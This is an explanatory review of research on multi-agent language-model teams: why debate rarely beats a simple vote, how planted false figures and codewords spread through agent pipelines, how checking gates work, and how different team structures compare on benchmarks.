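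In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent, itself included, that gave that answer. Take five identical agents that start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each has a belief of 0.7 in the right answer. If all five answer correctly, the weights become 12 and 3, and the belief rises to 0.8. If only two do, the weights become 9 and 6, and the belief falls to 0.6. On average 3.5 agents answer correctly, so the expected belief after the round is 10.5 / 15, which is still 0.7.

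The same holds for any belief p, total weight S and number of agents N:

expected new belief = (pS + pN) / (S + N) = p.

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its present value. A particular debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but debates have no overall tendency to do either.

Voting, rather than discussion, improves the team's answer. A majority of the five first answers is right 84% of the time, as in Condorcet's calculation, and a vote after one round of discussion is right about 83% of the time. By then all five agents have updated on the same first answers, so chance variation in those answers affects all the new ones in the same way.

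The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. The condition can fail when each agent reads only some of the others, for example when four agents in a ring read only their neighbours.

A stronger assumption is that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. A wrong answer then influences an agent as much as a right one, so discussion does not tend to lead agents to the truth. Whether real agents behave this way is an empirical question.

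Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate among five agents on seven question sets, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. They tested three communication structures and debates of two, three and five rounds.

| Average accuracy over seven question sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

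For Qwen, the gap between vote and debate comes entirely from arithmetic. The vote was right on 99% of the arithmetic questions, and the form of debate that did best overall was right on 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote was still about two points ahead without arithmetic. Further tests with GPT-4 and a larger Qwen model found little difference between the best debates and the vote. These models are weak by current standards, but the results give no reason to pay for several rounds of ordinary debate when a vote costs less.

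The experiments only partly fit the martingale model. Choi and colleagues describe individual agents' average accuracy as flat across rounds, which is true for several question sets. But the Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth on formal logic, and from 77% to 73% on school mathematics. Discussion seems to have made those agents worse, which the martingale model does not predict.

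The researchers also tried to steer debates towards correct answers. When they stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right, average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. The gain shows how much accuracy debates lose when agents abandon correct answers, but the method requires knowing those answers in advance. The researchers also tested versions without this requirement, in which agents kept an answer that matched the majority or sometimes switched to the majority's answer. The best of these reached 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

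### When discussion adds information

Later papers mostly accept the theorem but question whether agents merely count answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the effect of discussion into gains and losses. Let v be the share of questions on which the first vote is right, h the share on which it is wrong but at least one agent is right, and u the share on which no agent is right. Then

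gain over the vote = h·r + u·i − v·d,

where r is the rate at which discussion recovers a correct minority answer, i the rate at which it produces a correct answer nobody gave at first, and d the rate at which it overturns a correct majority.

In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions. Before discussion, a majority of the agents was right on 72% of the questions, and a minority was right on another 12%. If discussion turned half of those correct minorities into majorities and produced no correct answers on questions every agent had missed, accuracy would rise by six points, but overturning one in twelve correct majorities would cancel that gain. After five rounds, the vote was right on 76% of the questions, while the share on which any agent was right had fallen from 84% to 76%. Discussion had turned some correct minorities into majorities and eliminated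 the rest.

To test whether agents respond to good reasons, Zhao and colleagues kept the candidate answers fixed and changed only the text that one agent read. They used correct and incorrect arguments of similar length, with the stated answers removed. The correct arguments moved both tested models further towards the right answer on both sets of questions. The counting model rules out this effect.

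This ability seems to depend on the model and the task. Qwen2.5-3B gained nothing from discussion, while the newer Qwen3-4B did better than the vote. Across four teams and five question sets, a judging procedure was right 76.5% of the time when applied to the first answers and 78.5% when applied after three rounds of discussion. But on a set of mathematics problems, discussion made all four teams built on another model, OLMo3-7B, less accurate, even though correct minority answers were available.

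Discussion can also help if agents are more confident when they are right and the others give confident answers more weight. In the five-agent example, counting each correct answer twice would raise the average belief from 0.70 to about 0.75 after one round. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that belief in the right answer rises on average whenever both conditions hold.

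Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to report confidence more accurately and to use it. Debates among the trained agents beat the vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by one or two points, although the training itself may account for some of the gain. The researchers also generated ten first answers and started the debate with the five most varied. This raised the chance that a Qwen debate began with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91%, partly because ten attempts are more likely than five to include a correct one.

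Other work changes how agents interpret what they read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents so that their private critiques of the discussion tend to favour the correct answer, which also removes the martingale's neutrality between right and wrong answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025), who treat agents' answers as evidence about a hidden concept behind the question. Under their assumptions, debate can be more accurate than the first vote. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from a message.

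Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) state in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that a debate helps a judge only if its messages contain information about the answer that the judge does not already have. Instructing debaters to agree can remove such information. The researchers asked pairs of models to find errors in another model's work. Perfectly combining the two models' judgements would have eliminated 18% to 77% of the better model's mistakes. But when models of unequal ability sought consensus, their joint result was close to the average of their individual results, because the stronger model gave up correct judgements.

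### When inquirers share too soon

Cascade and debate models describe how agents combine evidence. Investigators also decide what evidence to gather next, and reading each other's results can lead them all to abandon the right line of inquiry.

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, modelled this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Scientists choose between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses the treatment that currently looks better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. Using the established treatment gives no information about the new one, so if everyone gives up on the new treatment, learning stops. In simulations, groups in which everyone saw all results settled on a treatment fastest. Groups arranged in a ring,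 where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but chose the better treatment more often.

For example, suppose the established treatment works 50% of the time and the new one either 60% or 40%. Four scientists each believe, with odds of 2 to 1, that the new treatment is better, and they are right. In each round, every scientist who still favours it tries it on one patient. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so a scientist gives up after seeing two more failures than successes.

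If all four scientists see every result, they all give up on the new, better treatment with probability 31/81, or 38%. A scientist working alone gives up with probability 4/9, or 44%, but four working separately all give up only 4% of the time. In the other 96% of cases, at least one keeps using the new treatment and collects results that can persuade the others. This helps only if the scientists eventually compare results. If they never do, each is more likely to end up with the worse treatment than if they had shared everything from the start.

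In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman applied the idea to research on stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach biopsies, and most researchers abandoned the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. Zollman found that strong initial opinions can protect a promising idea, as limited communication can, because scientists who hold them do not give up after one bad result. Combining the two can keep a group divided for too long.

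Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) tested the model over a wider range of settings. Limiting communication improved reliability only on hard problems, meaning those with few scientists, almost equally good treatments, or little data per round. In easier settings, well-connected groups were about as reliable as sparsely connected ones and reached the answer sooner. They concluded that reducing communication is poor general advice.

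In the four-scientist example, the advantage of isolation nearly disappears if each scientist treats 100 patients per round instead of one. A group that shared every result would then wrongly give up in fewer than one in ten thousand cases. Isolation could hardly lower that rate, but it would still delay the spread of good results.

### When to open the shared record

When agents judge the same question, the cascade model supports hiding their answers from one another until each has committed to one, though this need not apply to the whole team. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) both noted that a group can benefit when only some early agents answer independently. If eleven agents who are each right 70% of the time answer independently, every later agent can be right at least 92% of the time by following the majority of those eleven.

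The case for opening the record early is stronger when agents have different parts of a task and need each other's findings. The entries should then contain evidence that others can check. An accounts agent could post the freight figures and the page they came from, without claiming that freight caused the cost increase. The invoice agent could then compare the figures and would have less reason to abandon its own search.

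In Zollman's model, agents that share results while they work may also abandon a good approach too early. Suppose several agents are trying to repair a program whose tests sometimes fail at random. If one agent tries a good repair, sees a failure and posts that the approach does not work, the others may never try it. It then makes sense for a few agents to pursue separate approaches until each has had a fair trial. If the tests are reliable, Rosenstock and colleagues' results support sharing outcomes immediately, since another agent would only repeat the failure.

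A team can vote before its agents see and discuss each other's answers. The martingale result suggests keeping this first vote as the default, because exchanging verdicts doesn't improve on it. Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest also saving the minority answers, since discussion may erase a correct one. The team could then depart from the first vote only when an agent gives a reason that can be checked, such as a source the others missed or a test that rules out the majority's answer.

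These predictions assume that agents have at least partly independent evidence. If they use the same model and read the same misleading document, delaying the exchange of answers preserves little useful disagreement, and the team needs a different source or method to find the error.

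## Experiments that plant an error and follow it

The formulas for chains and votes assume a chance that later agents repair or repeat a mistake. Researchers can measure that chance by planting a known error at a chosen point in a team's work and recording where it goes, a method called fault injection. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the method to tests that imitated hardware faults in a computer's memory and processor. Engineers later applied it to networks and to software running on many machines, because serious faults there are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

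Agents also make mistakes of their own, so researchers need a clean run for comparison to tell what effect a planted error had. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), for example, gave a tool a wrong but correctly formatted value in one run and compared the outcome with a clean run of the same task. A run meant to be clean can still contain an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a travel-planning experiment in which a booking agent received instructions naming the wrong destination. In the clean runs, that agent's history and goals still named the wrong airport.

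### False figures in a financial report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed false figures through a pipeline that writes financial analyses. A Researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a short narrative, and a Reviewer checks the draft for internal consistency. Each later agent sees only the previous agent's output and cannot open the filings.

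The tasks came from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real filings, with answers from experts. For each of 140 questions, a script altered two or three numbers in the Researcher's text before the Analyst read it, for a total of 346 alterations. The script raised or lowered amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Singh and Pawar illustrate the effect with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which the Researcher reports as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to compute an 8.3% rise. The Writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the text. As in the freight example, each step makes the error more convincing.

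To measure how visible the alterations remained, Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims in all four agents' texts, without giving it the filings or the right answers. They also ran a simple program that compared the numbers in each text with reference data.

| Text examined | Found by the GPT-4o judge | Found by the number-matching program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
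| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors missed 8 of the 346 alterations in the first text and 82 in the last. Detection fell most when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The Reviewer's edits made little difference.

Some of the missed alterations may have been harmless because a later agent had left the altered figure out. A detector cannot find such a figure, and the published rates do not separate these cases from figures that were still there but hard to recognise. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on another model, 39% of the altered figures were missing from the final report even without any checks. A false conclusion can remain after the figure behind it is gone, but the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% probably overstates how much harder the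 errors became to recognise.

Stronger judges found more of the alterations. In the Researcher's text, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% and the much newer Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. All the models tested had more trouble with dollar amounts than with percentages, because a judge without the filings can only check whether a figure is plausible, and a large company's costs can be 15% too high and still look ordinary.

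### Does the timing of a check matter?

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the pipeline, with all agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. In the second, a number-matching program examined the finished report. In the third, the same program acted as a gate at each of the three hand-offs and sent its corrections to the next agent.

| | No check | Final check | Gate at each hand-off |
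|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any surviving alteration | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than method. The experiment cannot establish this, because no agent came after the final check to act on its flags. False figures therefore had to survive as often as in the unchecked pipeline, apart from chance differences between runs. The gates differed from the final check both in when they ran and in whether an agent could use their findings.

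A fairer test would let the final check send the report back with a list of corrections. As a rough guide, the number-matching program found 91.9% of the alterations in the first text and 67.1% in the last, so a late check would probably miss more, although some of the figures it missed would no longer be in the report. A late check would also leave more to repair, because replacing $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion does not remove the 8.3% rise or the story about supply chains. These are good reasons to check early, but the 42-point gap between the final check and the gates does not measure how much they matter.

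The gates also had better information than most working systems could give them. In the detection experiment, the program's reference data consisted of FinanceBench's answer key, the passages supporting the answers, and the Researcher's text before it was altered. Singh and Pawar do not list the gates' data separately, but they say the gates matched numbers against reference values, which implies the same kind of data.

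A company using such a pipeline would have the filings and might be able to locate the relevant passages, but it would not have an answer key and would never have an unaltered copy of the text being checked. A program with that copy only has to compare two versions, while a gate without it has to find the right figure in the filing, with the right year and unit, and may misread the page just as the Researcher did. The 16.2% survival rate is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of what a company would see.

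Singh and Pawar recommend placing the first gate straight after the Researcher. That gate caught 261 of the 346 alterations, and the other two raised the total only to 266. But the script planted every error just before the first gate. That gate could not catch a mistake introduced by the Analyst or the Writer, because both work after it.

Their estimate of how hard it is to catch errors later has a similar weakness. They report that 24.6% of errors escape the first gate, 48.3% the second and 89.3% the third, and take this as evidence that errors become almost irreversible once they are part of a narrative. But these percentages are based on all 346 alterations, including those no longer in the text. Only about 85 remained by the third gate, which caught 37. If those 37 were all among the 85, the third gate caught over 40% of the remaining errors.

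Multiplying the three escape rates, as the chain formula does with success rates, predicts that about 37 alterations would get past every gate, but 80 did. The gates used the same program and probably the same reference data, so they tended to miss the same figures.

It is also uncertain how much the gates reduce internal consistency. Consistency was 0.51 points lower with gates than with the final check, but the final check, which could not change anything, still scored 0.28 points above the unchecked pipeline. More than half of the apparent reduction could therefore be noise. Singh and Pawar did find one real problem with the gates. In 87 of the 266 cases the gates caught, the false figure disappeared but the next agent did not replace it with the correct one. They suggest giving the agent the correct value instead of a note asking it to make the correction.

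### Errors as a contagion

The financial pipeline has one route from the first agent to the last. In other teams a false claim can reach an agent from several directions and return to the agent that first made it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this spread as an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted a false claim by round t. It changes according to

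sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·sⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The adoption probability β is the chance that one message from an agent holding the claim persuades the reader. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round.

With β = 0.37, for example, an agent that reads one affected colleague adopts the claim 37% of the time. The probability rises to 1 − 0.63², or 60%, if it reads two, and to 84% if it reads four. The model treats each colleague as an independent attempt at persuasion, even if all four are repeating the same source.

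While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and the number of adopters grows if

β·ρ > δ.

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, the largest eigenvalue in absolute value of the matrix that lists who reads whom. It measures how fast the number of routes through the network multiplies per round in the long run. If five agents all read each other, every message has four readers, so ρ is 4. In a star of one orchestrator and four workers, the number of routes multiplies by four every two rounds, so ρ is 2. In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent, so ρ is 0.

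Xie and colleagues fitted the two rates to runs with five agents, five rounds and 20 trials per structure. They planted a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected when its output contained the codeword.

| Structure | Adoption probability β | Recovery rate δ | β × ρ | Agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98.2% |
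| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some links backwards | 0.85 | 0.020 | depends on the links drawn | 82.3% |

The threshold criterion fails for the one-way chain. Because ρ is zero, β·ρ cannot exceed δ, however readily the agents copy each other, so the criterion predicts that the codeword will not spread widely. In the experiment, it reached 92% of the agents. The criterion describes whether a claim keeps multiplying as it circulates, but claims do not circulate in a one-way chain, and a single pass is enough to spoil the pipeline's conclusion. The full equation does fit the chain's results, because it tracks the claim from one agent to the next.

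The threshold is not very informative for the other structures either, because the fitted recovery rates are so close to zero that almost any network with a loop exceeds it. The codeword had no meaning that could conflict with anything else the agents read, so they had little reason to drop it. The experiment therefore measured how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they believe a false statement. The good fit is weak evidence for the model, because its two adjustable rates had to match only four points on each curve.

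A second experiment placed a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. It tested six software frameworks for agent teams. In five, every agent adopted the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but a reviewer can reject such a notice only if it has other information about the data source.

In teams with an orchestrator, the infection rate depended heavily on where the error was planted. When the researchers planted it at the orchestrator, the rate was 100% in both frameworks they tested. When they planted it at a worker, the rates were 16% and 10%. This fits the description of the orchestrator as a single point of failure, and it also means that an orchestrator can contain a worker's error by not passing it on.

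Xie and colleagues also built a checking layer that splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed and, if necessary, with a knowledge base. The layer can block a message and ask the agent that wrote it to rewrite it. In the strictest setting, the final output was free of the planted claim in 94% of runs. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the blocking and rewriting, that share fell to 3%, about the same as with no checking. The final check in the financial pipeline also could not act on what it found.

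### Predicting spread from single agents

The contagion model gives all agents in a team the same adoption probability. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each agent's response separately and combine the results to predict what will happen to the whole team. They call their method REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

REPA runs each task twice, once unchanged and once with an altered input. A judge model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, from 0 (no difference) to 1. REPA uses many such pairs of runs to estimate how strongly each incoming message affects an agent's input, and how much of a difference in that input reaches the agent's output.

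In a simplified example, an analyst reads a researcher's output, and a writer reads the output of both. A false statement changes the researcher's input by 0.8.

- The researcher passes on half of any difference, so its output changes by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
- The analyst's input changes by 0.4. It also passes on half, so its output changes by 0.2.
- Each of the two messages has a weight of 0.5 in the writer's input, which changes by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The writer passes on 80% of that, so the final text changes by 0.24.

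The whole team therefore passes on 30% of the original difference (0.24 / 0.8). The direct route from researcher to writer accounts for 20 percentage points and the route through the analyst for 10.

Now suppose the false statement is in a task description that all three agents read, and that it enters the analyst's and the writer's inputs with a weight of 0.5. The analyst's input changes by 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8, and its output by 0.4. The writer's input changes by 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the final text by 0.64. The effect is more than two and a half times as large, although each agent responds as before.

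The full method does the same calculation with matrices, because it tracks four kinds of discrepancy, such as factual errors and irrelevance, and lets one kind lead to another. If G is the matrix for the whole team and z is the initial discrepancy, the predicted final discrepancy is Gz. When agents take several turns, REPA treats each turn as a separate step, so the calculation always runs forwards.

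Yu and colleagues tested six workflows: a sequence, parallel agents with a vote, debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback, and a mesh in which agents exchange messages directly. The agents ran on three Qwen models and answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. REPA ranked experimental conditions by how strongly errors spread, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 between predicted and measured ranks. A simpler method that related the initial discrepancy directly to the final one had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.58.

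REPA was less successful at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. It is therefore more useful for finding the most vulnerable arrangement than for estimating how often that arrangement will fail. In a separate test, it identified a disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most.

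Two features of the method limit what its predictions mean. It measures any change to the text, including an agent's correction of a mistake. Its weights are also never negative, so a larger discrepancy in one message can never reduce the predicted discrepancy in the final answer, even though a contradiction between two messages may prompt an agent to look for the source.

The accuracy results don't depend on REPA's assumptions. Giving the error to every agent that read the shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across the six workflows, depending on the model. Planting the error at a single agent lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate in runs without a planted error but still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

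The loss of accuracy varied by workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh and from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. But the contrast between shared and single errors held for every combination of model and workflow. When one agent receives a false statement, others may still have the correct documents. An error in the shared input is a common-cause failure, and adding messages between the agents does not restore the missing evidence.

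### Faulty agents in different structures

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared team structures more directly. They made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it introduced subtle mistakes or by altering its messages. By default, they altered a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message it sent. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and worked on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

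Average scores fell by 23.7 points out of 100 in linear teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, without explaining the difference. The average loss was largest in programming, at 22.6 points, and smallest in translation, at 4.7.

These labels cover quite different teams. In one of the two hierarchical systems, two agents debated before a judge, and one of the debaters was the faulty agent. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the only version of the program. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for having a second answer to compare than for having a manager.

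Zhou and colleagues' experiment on faulty messages, which used newer models, supports this reading. The hierarchical team had one supervisor and one worker. The sequential team passed a worker's findings to a verifier and then to a deciding agent. The flat team was the same chain plus a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent. The researchers lost, delayed, truncated or corrupted messages in over 15,000 runs. Under these faults, the flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential team in 3.3% and the hierarchical team in 3.2%.

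| Study | Structure that did best | What it had that the others lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Hierarchical | Several agents working on the same part of the task |
| Zhou and colleagues | Flat | A second route for the worker's findings |

The gap in Zhou and colleagues' results also depends on where they placed the faults. Most faults affected the worker's final hand-off, while the direct line carried a copy from before the fault. When they dropped the original request or the result of a tool call, the flat team had virtually no advantage, because the worker either had no findings yet or sent the same faulty ones down both lines. Their definition of success also favours the direct line, because on some tasks a correct answer counted as a failure if the expected evidence had not arrived with it.

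An agent can also recover by going back to the source. In website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues dropped a message containing a tool's result in 110 runs of the sequential and hierarchical teams. In 82 of these runs, the agents later fetched another table from the site, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs in which the agents didn't fetch another table failed.

Huang and colleagues tested two defences, telling agents to challenge what they received and adding an inspector that read and corrected every message. With both in place, a linear team of agents writing code, whose score had dropped from 76.2 to 43.3, recovered to 75.0. The inspector was another language model with no answer key, but it could succeed because a program and the description of what it should do are often enough to reveal a mistake. In the financial pipeline, a reviewer could not have learned from the hand-off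 that the true figure was $63.1 billion.

An error's form affects whether agents notice it. Language models were better at spotting broken syntax than code that ran but did the wrong thing. In three of Huang and colleagues' six systems, increasing the share of faulty lines per message from 40% to 60% improved the results, because the mistakes became obvious enough for other agents to demand a correction. Agents in all six systems accepted code that still contained a bug when a comment claimed the bug had been fixed.

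Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with damaged messages. When part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign of trouble. When the final hand-off did not arrive, none of the failures were silent. A simple check that all required fields are present could make some silent failures visible.

### What planted errors leave out

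Planting an error shows what happens after a mistake but not how often agents make one, so it doesn't measure a pipeline's overall error rate. If the first agent introduces a false figure in 2% of reports and 60.7% of false figures survive the pipeline, about 1.2% of final reports will contain a false figure from that agent. If the first agent errs in 20% of reports and the survival rate is the same, the share is about 12%.

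Natural errors also differ in kind from planted ones. Singh and Pawar's script changed amounts by at least 15%. They expect gates to catch a smaller share of errors below 5%, because the number-matching program accepts differences of up to 2%. The script also chose figures without regard to how hard they were to read, whereas natural errors are more common on difficult material, where similar models tend to make the same mistakes. A second model that reads the filing may therefore easily correct a planted error but repeat a natural one.

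In other ways, planted errors may be more severe than natural ones. Huang and colleagues' faulty agents made mistakes in every message by default, or had instructions to hide their mistakes. A normal agent may express doubt about a figure or correct it on a second reading.

Some planted errors even improved results. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, adding mistakes to one agent's messages raised a GPT-3.5 debate team's score on evaluating texts by up to 12.1%. In a programming example, one agent noticed the planted bug and asked for a correction, and the other agent fixed an older bug while rewriting the code. This is better evidence for asking agents to recheck their work than for adding errors.

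Spread can also be difficult to measure. Suppose a booking agent names the wrong airport and another agent replies that the airport is wrong. A judge that only checks for conflicts with the true travel plan may count the warning as a second error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* identifies this fault in the travel-planning experiment. The fault makes a team that discusses its mistakes look worse than one that ignores them. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by not counting a claim as adopted when an agent explicitly rejected it.

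Many of the tested models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are several generations behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact survival rates are unlikely to hold. Newer models should be better at noticing implausible figures, as Qwen3.5-397B already was. The results that depend on access to evidence are more likely to hold. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, switching to another model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the direct line rescued 19% to 27%.

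Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied natural errors rather than planted ones. They had teams of four small Qwen3 agents answer questions, then used the finished traces to estimate the risk that each agent was wrong. For each exchange, their method learns one effect for a sender that was right and another for a sender that was wrong, and weights them by the sender's estimated risk.

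For example, suppose an exchange with a sender who is wrong adds 1.0 to the log-odds that the receiver is wrong, and an exchange with a sender who is right subtracts 0.5. If the sender has a 30% chance of being wrong, the net effect is 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.7 × 0.5, or −0.05. Either effect can be negative, unlike REPA's weights, so the method can represent a receiver that discovers and corrects a mistake.

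In sequential teams, the method was better at telling wrong final answers from right ones when it followed risk over several steps. Its score rose from 0.631 to 0.655, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it is still a weak predictor. The traces also contained many cases in which the sender was right but the receiver went wrong. An experiment that only follows a planted error would not count these failures.

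## Comparisons of team structures on the same tasks

Experiments with planted errors show how far a mistake spreads, but developers also need to know which team structure gets more tasks right in ordinary use. Several studies have given the same tasks to teams with different structures, and some have also given them to a single agent. The studies disagree about which structure is best, partly because their tasks differ and partly because the same name can refer to quite different teams.

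### One agent and four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The teams were three independent agents, three agents that debated, three workers under an orchestrator, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers could also message each other. The study used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and covered 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark.

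| Tasks completed (benchmark) | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Office work with many tools (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
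| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

The largest gain was on financial analysis, where an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. The largest losses were on PlanCraft, where the teams' success rates were 39% (hybrid) to 70% (independent agents) lower than the single agent's.

Simplified traces in the paper suggest why. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The team with an orchestrator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. But looking up a recipe takes one step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so the recipe and inventory agents contributed only extra messages. Crafting also changes the inventory that the next step depends on, so agents can do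 little in parallel.

In the financial example, a single agent searched for news of a merger, then for company filings, and spent five more turns searching without researching the question broadly enough. The team divided the same question into regulation and news, company filings, and effects on operations. Three workers researched these in parallel, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

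Independent agents improved on financial analysis by 55% without any communication, about 70% of the improvement with an orchestrator. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from covering more material rather than from the orchestrator. The scoring may also have helped, because the benchmark grades answers against an expert-written list of points, and three combined reports can cover more of those points than one.

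Kim and colleagues report matching computation at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. The orchestrator's team and the single agent succeeded about equally often on average, yet the team had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the extra computation may explain part of the gain on financial analysis, and the losses on PlanCraft occurred despite it.

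In a smaller test on web research, the researchers mixed strong and weak models from the same company. Teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored two to five percentage points higher than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. A strong orchestrator apparently can't make up for weak research by its workers, even though the planted-error experiments showed that an orchestrator can ruin a whole task.

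### When a single agent is good enough

Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from these results: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The averages in the table fit this rule only loosely. Debate gained three points on office work, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and no team gained more than a point on command-line work, where the single agent succeeded 34% of the time.

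The rule fits individual models better. On the software and command-line benchmarks, it correctly predicted whether a team would help for 94% of model-benchmark pairs. On the software tasks, for example, an orchestrator raised GPT-5-nano's score from 5% to 35% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 50%. Each of these scores comes from only 20 tasks, so its margin of error is about 20 points either way. Some of the rule's accuracy could be luck, because a single agent that happens to do badly on its 20 tasks can fall below the threshold and is also easier for a team to beat.

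The paper calls this threshold its most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is less clear. Under the strictest test, which corrects for having only six benchmarks, the model's term for diminishing returns from more agents has a p-value of 0.105, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about one time in ten. The related claim that coordination hurts performance most on tasks with many tools also fails this test. The finding that tasks on which a single agent does well are also easier for teams passes it.

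The researchers also fitted an equation to predict the best structure for a task. Its predictions were correct for 87% of the combinations held back from the fitting. For each of three newer models on web research, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best.

### The error amplification factors

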